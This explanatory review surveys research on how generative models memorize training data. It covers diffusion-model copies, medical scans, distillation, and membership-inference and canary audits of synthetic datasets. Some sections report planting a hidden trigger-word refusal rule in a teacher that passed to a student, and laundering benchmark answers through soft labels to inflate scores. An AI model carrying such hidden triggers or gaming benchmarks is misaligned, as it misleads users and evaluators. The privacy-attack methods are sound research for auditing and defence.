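They then trained 16 small models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny photographs, giving each model a random half. From these models they generated about a million pictures without prompts. A fixed distance cutoff could not reliably identify copies, because any two pictures of blue sky are close to each other. They instead counted a generated picture as a copy if it was unusually close to one training image compared with the other training images nearest to it. This method found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the collection.

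### Generalizing first and memorizing later

The generators in those searches are now several years old. Work in 2025 and 2026 has done more to explain when and how copies arise than to find more of them. The first question is why a model produces anything new when a perfect version of it would only copy its training examples.

Whether a model copies its training images seems to depend on how long it is trained relative to the size of its dataset. According to the summary in Sharma and Martiniani's *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) found that a model starts to produce good new images after about the same amount of training whatever the size of its dataset. It starts to reproduce training images later, after an amount of training roughly proportional to the number of images. If copying begins after 10,000 training steps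 with 1,000 images, it would begin after about a million steps with 100,000 images, and a developer who stopped well before then would have a good generator that seldom copies.

Larger datasets offer less protection against memorization when developers also train for longer, as they often do. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on this with X-rays. When the researchers trained on 20,000 images with the same number of passes through the data as for smaller sets, their detector counted 17.7% of the images as memorized. When they instead kept the number of training steps the same, so that the model saw each image fewer times, the figure was 5.7%.

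Which examples a model memorizes first is less settled. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found that diffusion models memorize typical examples before unusual ones. One might expect the opposite, since most of a model's remaining error comes from unusual examples once it has learned the general pattern. They trained models on 20,000 strings from an artificial grammar that allows more than 6 billion, so a generated string is very unlikely to match a training string by chance. The models first reproduced strings built from common parts, even though no string occurred twice in the training data. Datasets with more rare material took longer to memorize. The researchers saw the same preference in models trained on images.

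They also measured the copying of parts. A generated fragment can match the training set by luck, so they subtracted the matches that a fair sampler would produce. If the training set contains a share $f$ of all valid fragments, and $N_c$ of $N_g$ valid generated fragments appear in it, the estimated share of copying is

$$\lambda = \frac{N_c - N_g f}{N_g(1-f)}$$

For example, if the training set contains 20% of the valid fragments and 60% of the generated fragments appear in it, $\lambda$ is 0.5. Like the definition of carry-over, $\lambda$ counts only the matches that would not have happened anyway. Early in memorization, the models produced too many of the common fragments. Stopping training at that stage avoids most whole copies, but the generator still overuses those fragments.

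The three unusual images from Imagen don't fit this pattern well, and Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which rare texts were overrepresented among memorized ones. The findings may be compatible, since being memorized early is different from being memorized at all, and an artificial grammar is much more regular than web text. But it would be rash to assume that an ordinary-looking record is safe.

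Some memorized scenes are also very stable. Sharma and Martiniani took a picture, added a lot of noise, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it, and repeated this thousands of times without a prompt. The pictures changed for a while and then settled. One run produced a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, then a room with a white couch for about as long. Both were template scenes from online shops, in which sellers paste different artworks onto the same wall. The model restored the room each time from an image that was almost all noise, while the artwork on the wall kept changing.

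Many of these memorized images rarely appear in standard sampling. Releasing only synthetic images may therefore expose much less training data than releasing the generator, since anyone with the generator can run this kind of search.

### Medical scans

Medical imaging datasets are small, and there is strong interest in sharing synthetic versions of them. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) lists earlier diffusion models trained on scans from as few as 30 patients, and warns that models trained on so few patients are likely to memorize their scans.

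In *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis*, Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on 242 small three-dimensional images of heart arteries from 65 patients. They generated 1,000 synthetic images, found the closest one to each training image, and had two people decide together whether it was a copy. The model had memorized 59% of the training images. Training it on randomly altered versions of the images, a common technique called augmentation, reduced this to 41%.

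They repeated the test with 904 knee MRI scans and 3,600 synthetic ones, but checked only 150 randomly chosen pairs by hand. Of these, 33% were copies. Later papers, such as *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI Synthesis* (Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues, 2025), report this as 33% of the training set. The extrapolation is fair because each pair belonged to a different training scan, but with 150 pairs the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 40%.

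These percentages measure how much of the original corpus was copied, not how much of the synthetic data consists of copies. The 2024 study measured both, using ordinary sampling to generate as many images as the training set held. On average, 37.2% of the training images were copied, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies of real patients' scans.

The definition of a copy is looser here than in the search of Stable Diffusion. The detector flagged a synthetic image if it was closer to a training image than 95% of the training images were to their nearest match in a separate set of real scans. Two radiologists each graded 50 flagged X-rays. They judged that 6 were not copies and found that most of the rest had small structural differences, such as missing vessels.

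Augmentation helped the X-ray model much more than the heart model. It reduced the share of copies among the X-ray model's synthetic images from 54.5% to 7.3%, and the share of training images memorized from 32.6% to 5.6%. That 5.6% may include little real copying, because the detector also produced false positives. When the researchers ran it on 10,000 synthetic X-rays and real X-rays that the generator had never trained on, it wrongly counted 5.9% of the real ones as memorized.

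### How often copies turn up in ordinary use

The quality of a synthetic dataset depends on what the generator reproduces when a developer asks it for data, which can be far less than a deliberate search would extract. *Language Log's Extracting training data from LLMs* quotes a 2023 abstract describing an attack that made a language model emit training text at 150 times its normal rate.

The search of 175 million Stable Diffusion pictures found copies of 94 different training images. Each image accounted for at least 10 of the 500 pictures generated for its caption, so the search produced between 940 and 47,000 copies of these 94 images. Dividing 94 by 175 million, which gives about one in two million, therefore understates the share of pictures that were copies. However, the captions belonged to the most repeated images in the corpus, so the search is likely to overstate how often ordinary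 prompts produce copies.

Several experiments come closer to ordinary use:

| What the generator learned from | Pictures generated | Share that were copies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 242 heart images | 242 | 83% to 92% | Dar and colleagues, 2024 |
| 904 knee MRI scans | 904 | 76% to 87% | Dar and colleagues, 2024 |
| 1,000 brain MRI scans | 1,000 | 37% to 51% | Dar and colleagues, 2024 |
| 10,000 X-rays | 10,000 | 54.5% | Dar and colleagues, 2024 |
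| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) | about 1 million | at least 0.02% to 0.03% | Nasr and colleagues |
| More than 2 billion web images | 9,000 | about 1.9% above a similarity threshold | Somepalli and colleagues |

The rows can't be strictly compared because their definitions of a copy vary too much. The CIFAR-10 figures come from two publicly available models, which reproduced 232 and 301 different training images. These counts are minimums because Nasr and colleagues counted each training image only once, however often a model reproduced it.

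The last row comes closest to an ordinary copying rate for a large text-to-image generator, but it needs the most careful interpretation. Somepalli and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 random captions from its training data and found about 170 pictures with a similarity above 0.5 to some training image. They saw a lot of copying above that level, but often only of a background or an object. The figure could be too high because captions from the training data may contain phrases that trigger copies, or too low because they searched less than 0.6% of the training images for matches. None of the pictures copied the image whose caption had prompted it, so comparing each picture only with that image would have found no copies.

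The same researchers generated 1,000 pictures in each of 100 categories with a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and found no significant copying. Dai and Gifford estimate that commercial-scale generators copy about one picture in a million, which is even lower than the CIFAR-10 rate. The ordinary copying rate depends on the generator, and developers can't look it up.

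For text, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) measures the share of a model's output that consists of strings of at least 50 characters found word for word on the internet. The models produced such text in response to harmless prompts, and at similar rates in real conversations with users. Expository writing overlapped 3 to 10 times as much as creative writing, and many developers ask generators for expository text such as textbooks and tutorials. Most responses had little overlap, but a few consisted largely of long existing passages.

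Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, though, so some of the matches will be stock phrases. The overlap is therefore an upper estimate of how much text carried over word for word from particular documents on the internet.

### What a small check can rule out

Low rates still matter because synthetic datasets are large. If one picture in 10,000 is a copy, a dataset of a million pictures contains about 100 copies. Suppose the developer checks 1,000 pictures at random. The chance of finding no copy at all is

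$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

So nine times out of ten the check comes back clean. To see what a clean check does rule out, let $p$ be the true rate and $n$ the number of pictures checked. Rates high enough to give a clean result less than 5% of the time satisfy

$$(1-p)^n < 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad p > \frac{3}{n}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, the developer can rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 copies in a million pictures. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the developer would need to check about 30,000 pictures and find no copies. To rule out rates above one in a million, the developer would need to check about 3 million and find none.

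This assumes that the check detects every copy in the sample. The 2024 detector for medical images found 83.3% of the copies in a hand-labeled sample of X-rays. At that detection rate, finding no copies in 1,000 images only rules out copy rates above about 0.36%. The sample also has to come from the same prompts as the dataset, in the same proportions, because copies can cluster around a few captions. The 100 copies might be 100 different photographs or the same photograph 100 times, which could affect whether a student memorizes any of them.

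### Deduplication and filters

Repeated images are easier to extract, so an obvious remedy is to remove the repeats before training the generator. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, and the number of training images they could recover fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They expected more benefit for generators trained on web-scale data, where copying depended much more strongly on repetition. Somepalli and colleagues found the same dependence in Stable Diffusion, where the training images copied most closely had 34.1 duplicates on average, compared with 11.6 for a random image.

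Deduplication does nothing for a small dataset in which every scan is already unique. It can also miss images that are only partly the same. A tool that compares whole images may keep hundreds of shop pictures that show the same room with different art on the wall, and the generator then learns the room from all of them. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, calls the resulting near-copies template verbatims, and found that newer generators still produced them even when their developers had removed duplicates from the training data. This is hard to fix because common parts can lead to memorization without any duplicates, as the work with artificial grammars showed.

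The other remedy is to filter the synthetic data for anything too similar to the original corpus. This requires access to the corpus, which a developer who uses someone else's generator usually doesn't have. It also requires a good measure of similarity. Scardace and colleagues argue that detectors built for everyday pictures miss the fine anatomical detail that distinguishes one patient's brain from another's. They trained a detector for brain scans and tested it on 13,170 expert-labeled pairs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of copies found with the share of flagged pairs that were copies, was on average 52% higher than the best existing method's.

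Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, monitor the generator as it produces an image, so they don't need its training corpus. They used a small set of ordinary prompts to measure how much the image normally changes at each step, and found that the changes are abnormally large when Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a memorized image. Keeping the changes within the normal range eliminated memorized images in their tests. However, finding none in a test sample only limits how high the true rate could be, and the result comes from an old generator whose memorized prompts researchers already knew.

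An imperfect filter can still be worth using. On hand-labeled X-rays, the 2024 medical detector passed 94.2% of the images that weren't copies. If it did equally well on a million images that included 100 copies, it would remove about 83 of the copies and about 58,000 harmless images. The developer could easily generate 58,000 more, but would have to filter those too. A stricter threshold would catch some of the remaining 17 copies but discard more harmless images, which is usually an acceptable tradeoff when the copies are of patients' scans.

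## Whether the student memorizes what its generator memorized

A copy that passes every filter enters the student's training data, but the student may not memorize it. Researchers have studied this memorization mainly in distillation. Some student models inherited almost nothing of what the teacher had memorized, while others gave memorized answers to questions they had never seen.

### A large teacher and a small student

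Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, ran the most detailed test. They fine-tuned a teacher, the 12-billion-parameter language model Pythia 12B, on a million web passages of 256 tokens each. They then trained a student, Pythia 1.4B, to match the teacher's soft labels on the same passages. They also fine-tuned another copy of Pythia 1.4B on the passages without a teacher, as a baseline for what a model of the student's size memorizes by itself.

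A passage counted as memorized if a model, given its first 50 tokens and always picking the most likely next token, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorized 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The order was the same for two other model families, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, and for two other datasets. The student also predicted new text slightly better than the baseline, so its lower rate of memorization wasn't simply a result of learning less.

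Borkar and colleagues call a passage inherited if the teacher and the student memorized it but the baseline did not. With $M_T$, $M_S$ and $M_B$ for the sets of passages that each model memorized, the share inherited is

$$\frac{|(M_T \cap M_S) \setminus M_B|}{|M_T \setminus M_B|} = \frac{18}{1{,}955} \approx 0.9\%$$

The count pools three training runs each of the student and the baseline, so it depends less on chance variation in any single run.

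This definition of inheritance is narrower than carry-over. The student memorized 706 passages, but 676 of them don't count as inherited because the baseline had memorized them too. Most of these were easy passages, which compress well and which a small model predicts easily. If the corpus had lacked them, the student would probably not reproduce all of them. The 0.9% therefore measures only what the teacher added to what a small model would have memorized anyway.

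In the other families, inherited passages made up 13% (OLMo-2) and 27% (Qwen-3) of what the student memorized, compared with about 2.5% for Pythia. But those teachers had memorized far more. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the Qwen-3 student inherited 2% to 3% of what its teacher alone had memorized.

Borkar and colleagues attribute the low figures to the training target. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a model to give the real next token a probability near 100%, even in a passage too hard for a model of its size, so the model memorizes the passage. Soft labels let the student stay uncertain where it can't match the teacher. Their temperature of 2 probably helps as well. If a teacher gives the real token 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over 100 tokens, a temperature of 2 lowers the 99% to about 50%. Higher temperatures reduced memorization further.

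The student in this experiment trained on the original passages. At every position it received the real text so far, and only the target came from the teacher. The result shows that soft labels make a student less likely to memorize text it trains on. Training on purely synthetic text is different, because the student would see a memorized passage only if the teacher generated it. Most passages would never appear in the student's training data, but those that did would be ordinary text without soft labels.

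In a follow-up, the researchers deleted from the original text the 706 passages that the student had memorized, then distilled a new student from the same teacher, which still had 694 of them memorized. The new student memorized only four passages, none of them among the 706. The teacher's soft labels on other text apparently didn't transmit the deleted passages.

### When the teacher writes the text

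Borkar and colleagues also ran a version closer to training on synthetic data. They gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it write the remaining 206, and trained a student on the result as ordinary text. The teacher had memorized 3,327 passages, so their real continuations went into the synthetic data. The student memorized 723 of these passages, about 22%. The baseline, which trained on the real text, had also memorized 673 of those 723, so the other 50 count as inherited. That is almost three times as many as with soft labels, but only 2.6% of the 1,955.

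It is hard to say whether a student would memorize more or less from ordinary synthetic data. Every prompt here was the real opening of a training passage, and the teacher always chose the most likely next token, both of which encourage the teacher to copy. But the web passages contained no duplicates, so each copy appeared only once in the synthetic dataset. The experiment did not test a generator that writes the same memorized paragraph thousands of times.

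In machine translation, students have memorized more of the original data than models trained on it directly. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained large translation models on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, then trained smaller models on these teachers' translations of the same source sentences. The students reproduced the original human translations 3.4% more often than baselines of the same size trained on the human translations.

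The gap was much wider for extractive memorization, in which a model produces the whole original translation when given at most three quarters of the source sentence. One student, given the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago team" without the words for "in football", still produced "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". Among the translations that the models reproduced, the share memorized this way was 57% higher for the students than for the baselines. Yet the students' training data included only the 18.4% of original translations that their teachers had reproduced.

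A likely reason is that a teacher's translations are more regular than human ones, which makes them easier for a small model to learn. But translations that the teacher could produce mainly because it had trained on that exact pair did not stand out in the students' output. This fits the Pythia result, in which the passages that only a large model could memorize mostly did not carry over to the student. Dankers and Raunak cut the students' extractive memorization by about 24% on average, with large differences between language pairs, by briefly fine-tuning the teacher on high-quality pairs before it wrote the translations.

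Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, trained teachers on 5,500 written instructions with responses and used a separate 5,500 to distill students by six methods. The students could reproduce 11.35% of the samples that the teacher had memorized. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.9%, because it counts any text that both models produce and doesn't subtract what the student would have written without the teacher. Extraction worked best on classification and on questions about a supplied passage, where a competent model may well produce the same words on its own.

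### Image generators that work in fewer steps

Consistency distillation trains a student to make a picture in one or a few steps instead of the many a diffusion model needs. The student learns to predict the same finished picture from each of two neighboring points on the teacher's path from noise to picture.

In *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, Jiang and Zou (2026) applied this method to teachers that copied heavily. When the teachers were trained on only 3,000 to 6,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 18% to 22% of their pictures closely matched a training image, according to a model built to detect copies, compared with 0.4% to 2.8% of their students' pictures. With 5,000 to 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the share was 17% to 30% for teachers and 2% to 3% for students.

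The students memorized less than the teacher, even though they started from the weights of a pretrained diffusion model and trained on noisy versions of the same real images for as many steps. Jiang and Zou analyze a simplified network to explain why. In that network, the consistency objective puts nearly all of its learning signal into features that many images share, and only about 1% into features tied to individual images.

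The effect on picture quality depended on how much the teacher had memorized. The researchers measured quality with FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. When the teacher memorized moderately, the student's score eventually became better than the teacher's. When the teacher's output consisted largely of memorized images, the student copied much less than the teacher, but its score stayed worse. Their theory suggests that distillation also weakens some of the less prominent shared features. A teacher that copies heavily may also get an undeservedly good score, since copies of real photographs have realistic statistics.

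Copying was harder to get rid of when training images were repeated. In one test, the researchers repeated 50 images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes five times. In those classes, copies made up 75% of the teacher's pictures and 34% of the student's. The reduction in copying was also smaller with a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 200 captioned pictures, each repeated ten times. The average similarity to training images fell only from 0.36 to 0.34 in one setting, and the student's pictures matched their prompts slightly less well.

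### Answers the student never saw

Soft labels can also pass on a memorized item that appears nowhere in the student's data. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on inputs with randomly chosen labels. They then trained students on the teachers' soft labels for some of these inputs and tested the students on the rest.

Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a student without a teacher can only guess the labels of unseen examples. Any accuracy above chance must have come from what the teacher memorized. The same inference fails with photographs, because a student that labels an unseen picture correctly may simply have learned what birds look like.

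The simplest case shows how the answers get through. Suppose the teacher multiplies the $d$ numbers that describe an input $x$ by $d$ weights $w$ and adds up the results. The label is the sign of this score. A teacher of this kind can memorize up to about $2d$ random labels. The student sees the scores for $m$ of the inputs:

$$z_i = w \cdot x_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m$$

Each score is one linear equation in the $d$ unknown weights. Once $m$ reaches $d$, the student can usually solve for $w$ exactly and then give the teacher's answer to every input. For example, if a teacher with 1,000 weights has memorized 1,500 random labels, a student that sees 1,200 of the scores can work out the weights and get the other 300 labels right. A plain label would reveal only the sign of each score, and so much less about the weights. The teacher can memorize at most about $2d$ labels, so even when it is at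 capacity, the student needs the scores for at least half of them to recover the rest perfectly.

Larger networks also leak memorized labels, though they don't allow such a neat solution. Behrens and Zdeborová fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random labels. Students trained on this model's soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences got 21%, 52% and 65% of the remaining labels right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. In a smaller network, setting the lowest probabilities in each soft label to zero made the students less accurate on unseen items. Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that the common practice of revealing only the top few probabilities would block some of this leakage.

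These students had the same architecture as their teachers, and the teachers only output one short list. The Pythia student had less than an eighth of its teacher's parameters and trained on a million varied passages, so it probably couldn't reproduce the teacher's whole function. This may be why the deleted passages didn't reappear.

### Test answers hidden in other questions

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) show in *Data Laundering* that this kind of leak can inflate benchmark scores. They trained a teacher on the questions and answers of GPQA, a test of difficult science questions with four options each. They then used the teacher's soft labels on medical exam questions from another dataset to train a student. The student, a two-layer version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 74% on GPQA. With ordinary training on the medical questions, it scored 26%, about chance.

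The training loss mixed the medical questions' real answers with the teacher's soft labels. The student stayed at 26% with no weight on the soft labels but reached 48% with a weight of only 10%. The medical content was largely unnecessary, since the student still scored 50% when the researchers replaced every answer option with the same string of a's. Repeated distillation lowered the score only slightly, from 75% to 72% in a chain of five students, each trained only on the soft labels of the one before.

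The effect varied a lot between models. The student that scored 74% was the same size as its teacher. The two-layer student of a 12-layer BERT teacher scored 59%, and students from the newer Llama family scored between 32% and 39% after distillation on the medical questions.

Many developers get only sampled text from a teacher. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether benchmark answers can pass through that too. A student trained on number sequences from a teacher that had been trained on GPQA scored 29.8% on the benchmark, compared with 28.3% when the teacher had not. The difference is three questions out of 198, and most of the results come from a single training run. The gap was wider when students were trained on the teachers' answers to ordinary questions, 31.3% compared with 26.3%, but a difference of ten questions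 is still weak evidence. Gains were larger on a second benchmark, ARC-Challenge, but that teacher had been trained only on the practice questions, so it could pass on skill but not memorized test answers.

Soft labels did no better than samples on GPQA in this study, but they made a large difference in whether students learned a rule planted in the teacher, which was to refuse any request containing certain words. Students trained on sampled text almost never followed the rule, while one trained on soft labels refused 85.5% of such requests. The rule would rarely have appeared in the teacher's samples, because most prompts did not contain those words.

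### Finding the original records through the student

A student that can't reproduce a record may still reveal that the record was in the teacher's training set. Some researchers had proposed distillation as a privacy measure because the student never trains on the private data. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this with membership inference in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. They trained many teachers with and without a given record, distilled a student from each, and learned how the record's presence changed the student's predictions. They then used that difference to infer whether a new student's teacher had trained on the record.

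On average, the attack worked less well on students than on their teachers, but for many individual records it worked nearly as well. The researchers traced the leak to the teacher's answers about other images. In one case, they could tell with 73% accuracy whether a picture of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training set, using only the teacher's predictions for ten other pictures. Only two of the ten showed birds. The rest had similar red tones, and training on the parrot had slightly raised the probability the teacher assigned to "bird" for them.

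Later tests on language models also found that distillation leaves traces of the teacher's training data in the student. Zhang and colleagues scored attacks by how often they ranked a record from the teacher's training set above one from outside it, where guessing scores 0.5. The best attack scored between 0.64 and 0.83 on the students, depending on the distillation method. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares 12 pairs of models and finds that the teachers protected their training records better than the students did, which suggests that distillation can weaken privacy.

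*Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* extends the question to four ways of replacing private images. Coreset selection keeps only the most informative real images, so its data isn't synthetic. Dataset distillation optimizes a small set of artificial images until they have the same effect on training as the full set. Data-free distillation trains a generator to make images that suit the teacher, and the student then learns the teacher's soft labels for them. The fourth method fine-tunes a diffusion model on the private images and uses it to generate new versions of them.

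The researchers planted mislabeled images among the private CIFAR-10 data, because models memorize such images especially strongly. They then measured the share of planted images that an attack could detect while wrongly flagging at most one in 1,000 images from outside the private data. For comparison, they trained models on the private images with differential privacy, using a standard method that limits each image's effect on every update and adds noise.

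| Training method | What the final model trained on | Test accuracy | Planted images detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | All the private images | 94.8% | 100% |
| Coreset selection | 20,000 private images | 92.6% | 72.9% |
| Data-free distillation | Generated images with soft labels | 92.1% | 43.4% |
| Fine-tuned diffusion model | New versions of private images | 82.6% | 12.7% |
| Dataset distillation | 10,000 optimized images | 80.4% | 0.2% |
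| Differential privacy, higher accuracy | Private images | 90.4% | 9.3% |
| Differential privacy, stronger protection | Private images | 83.3% | 0.4% |

Data-free distillation is the most informative case because its images look nothing like the private ones. One generated image looked little like a planted image, but the teacher gave the two almost identical scores, with a correlation of 0.999. By learning those scores, the student also learned some of what the teacher had memorized.

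The low figure for dataset distillation, which comes from a version that started from public images, should be read with caution. When the same method started from private images, the attack still detected only 1.5%, even though the private pictures were recognizable in the result. The attack also did little better than guessing against a diffusion model that works from text prompts alone, but that result is not very informative because the test relies on mislabeled images, and the wrong labels never entered the process.

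### Temperature, size and starting weights

Raising the temperature made the Pythia student memorize less, but Jagielski and colleagues found that it made membership easier to detect, and Behrens and Zdeborová found that it helped students recover hidden labels. These findings are compatible. A high temperature puts less weight on one exact next token, so the student recites less, but it also raises the teacher's small probabilities, which contain traces of other records. A developer who raises the temperature to prevent recitation may therefore make the records easier to detect.

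The student's size matters because memorizing takes capacity. A small student does not retain most of the passages that only a large teacher could memorize, while a student as large as its teacher can come close to copying the teacher's whole function. Zhang and colleagues found that smaller students leaked less about the teacher's records but were also less useful.

The student's starting weights matter too. The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to remove something from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. A few steps of fine-tuning usually bring the knowledge back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that this happens even when the model is trained to imitate one that never saw the unwanted material, presumably because its old weights still hold the knowledge. When a student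 with random starting weights imitated an unlearned teacher, it acquired the wanted behavior but not the suppressed capability. Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they also developed a compromise that starts the student as a copy of the teacher with some noise added to its weights.

Most developers who train on synthetic text start from a pretrained model and use samples rather than soft labels. The student will then probably not memorize a passage that the generator wrote only once, unless the passage is easy to memorize or already familiar to the base model. A passage that the generator writes repeatedly is a greater risk, since repetition in the synthetic data should affect the student as repetition in the original corpus affected the generator. Removing duplicates from the synthetic data should reduce this risk, but it does not limit what soft labels reveal.

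## Detecting a person's record when nothing has been copied

The claim of clean lineage assumes that synthetic data carries over only what the generator copies. Membership inference tests this assumption for individual records by trying to determine whether a given record was in the training corpus. That may be all an intruder wants to know about a patient's file. If everyone in the corpus was treated at an HIV clinic, for instance, it reveals that the patient was treated there too.

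### What counts as detection

Take a record $x$ and a corpus $C$. A coin flip decides whether the developer trains the generator with $x$ in the corpus or without it. The generator then writes a synthetic dataset $D$. The attacker sees $D$ and $x$ but not the coin, computes a score, and answers "member" if the score is above some threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are

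$$\text{TPR} = \Pr[\text{“member”} \mid x \in C], \qquad \text{FPR} = \Pr[\text{“member”} \mid x \notin C]$$

The difference between the two rates is the carry-over of $x$ into the synthetic data, as measured by the attacker's answer. If $D$ reveals nothing about $x$, the rates are equal. Researchers often summarize the attacker's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

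Averages of this kind can hide severe leakage. Suppose an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members recognizes ten of the members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. It will be right 50.25% of the time, which looks like a failure, even though those ten people have no protection. Researchers therefore also report the TPR at a low FPR, usually 1%. An attacker who only guesses catches 1% of the members at that setting.

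Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, found that the risk of detection varied widely between people in tables of census and hospital records. Their attacker trained generators on samples from the same population, with and without one target person, and then trained a classifier to tell the synthetic datasets apart by summary statistics such as averages and category counts. In each dataset, five people chosen at random were almost perfectly safe, but most of the five unusual people tested, such as patients with very large bills, were not. For one hospital patient and one generator, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate was above 0.995, so the attacker was almost never wrong. Even with a generator that drew each column independently of the others, the difference was above 0.68 for one person in the census data. Because the researchers picked the unusual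 people by hand and tested only ten targets per dataset, the results can't show how many people are this exposed.

### The Canary's Echo

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, ran the test on text from a language model. Their private data were 43,296 excerpts from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) and 120,000 news articles (AG News). They wrote or set aside 1,000 test records, called canaries, and planted about half of them in the corpus, repeating each one 12 times. They fine-tuned the language model Mistral 7B on the result and prompted it for examples, such as a sentence with a positive sentiment, until they had as many synthetic examples as real ones. Synthetic data made without canaries was good enough to train classifiers, which were about one percentage point less accurate than those trained on real data for the reviews and about four points less accurate for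 the news.

The attacker gets only the synthetic text and counts pairs of neighboring words in it. If $N$ is the number of times a word or pair occurs and $V$ is the number of different words, the estimated probability that word $w_j$ follows word $w_{j-1}$ is

$$P(w_j \mid w_{j-1}) = \frac{N(w_{j-1}w_j)+1}{N(w_{j-1})+V}$$

The product of these probabilities along a canary, $\alpha$, measures how well the canary fits the synthetic text. A plain sentence fits any set of film reviews, so a high $\alpha$ alone is weak evidence. The attacker therefore runs the whole pipeline four more times, twice with the canary in the corpus and twice without it, and divides $\alpha$ by its average over those runs. An unusually high ratio suggests that the canary was in the original corpus.

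When the canaries were real sentences from the same sources, the attack reached an AUC of 0.74 on the reviews and 0.68 on the news. At a 1% false positive rate, it correctly identified 10.4% of the members in the reviews and 5.0% in the news. A simpler attack, which looked for synthetic examples similar to the canary, reached an AUC of at most 0.60. An attacker who could query the fine-tuned model reached 0.91 on the reviews and 0.99 on the news.

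Auditors usually make canaries strange on purpose, because a model has to memorize a string it can't predict, and that makes strange canaries the easiest to detect by querying the model. They work poorly when only synthetic text is available, because a model that has memorized a random string still won't write it when asked for a film review. As Meeus and colleagues made the canaries stranger, attacks that queried the model became more accurate, while attacks that used only the synthetic text fell toward chance. An auditor who planted only random strings could therefore conclude that a release was safe when more ordinary records were leaking.

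Their redesigned canary starts with the opening words of a real example and continues with unlikely text. The familiar opening gives the generator a reason to start down that path, and the odd continuation is what it has to memorize. They kept the overall strangeness of the canaries constant, repeated each one 16 times, and varied the length of the natural opening:

| Natural words at the start | Reviews: AUC | Reviews: caught at 1% FPR | News: AUC | News: caught at 1% FPR |
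|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 8.1% | 0.692 | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.715 | 5.7% | 0.646 | 5.3% |
| 20 | 0.725 | 6.9% | 0.716 | 6.9% |
| 30 | 0.760 | 6.9% | 0.710 | 5.5% |
| All | 0.741 | 10.1% | 0.676 | 3.9% |

The mixed canaries have the best AUC in both datasets, but they never have the best catch rate at 1% FPR. That could be noise, since 1% of about 500 non-members is five records. The theoretical case for the redesign is sound, but these results support it only modestly.

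Very little of the canaries' wording reached the synthetic text. On average, 29.6 of the 49 word pairs in a 50-word canary appeared somewhere in the synthetic data when the canary had been in the corpus, and 28.0 when it had not. Runs of eight words almost never appeared in either case. The canary the attack identified most confidently was 296 characters long, and its longest match with any synthetic example was 52 characters. That match came from an odd repeated phrase, "Embed from Getty Images". The phrase didn't appear in the output of two other models trained on the same canary, so whether a record leaves a visible trace depends partly on chance.

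This attacker has unrealistic advantages. The comparison runs require the rest of the private corpus and the developer's training recipe. It is fair to assume that an auditor has these, but not that a stranger who downloads the dataset does. Repeating the canary matters even more, because most people's records occur only once. Meeus and colleagues estimate that a canary has to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as it is through the model.

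### Training a model to find the traces

A stronger audit uses a student as the detector. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned the language model Gemma 3 12B on about 466,000 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, with 3,000 canaries among them, and had it write 100,000 synthetic emails. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on the synthetic emails and measured how much more probable each canary had become:

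$$s(x) = \log P_{\text{student}}(x) - \log P_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Word counts capture only the pairs that occur, while a language model can also detect small shifts in topic and phrasing across the whole dataset. The method doesn't require access to the real emails or repeated runs of the pipeline.

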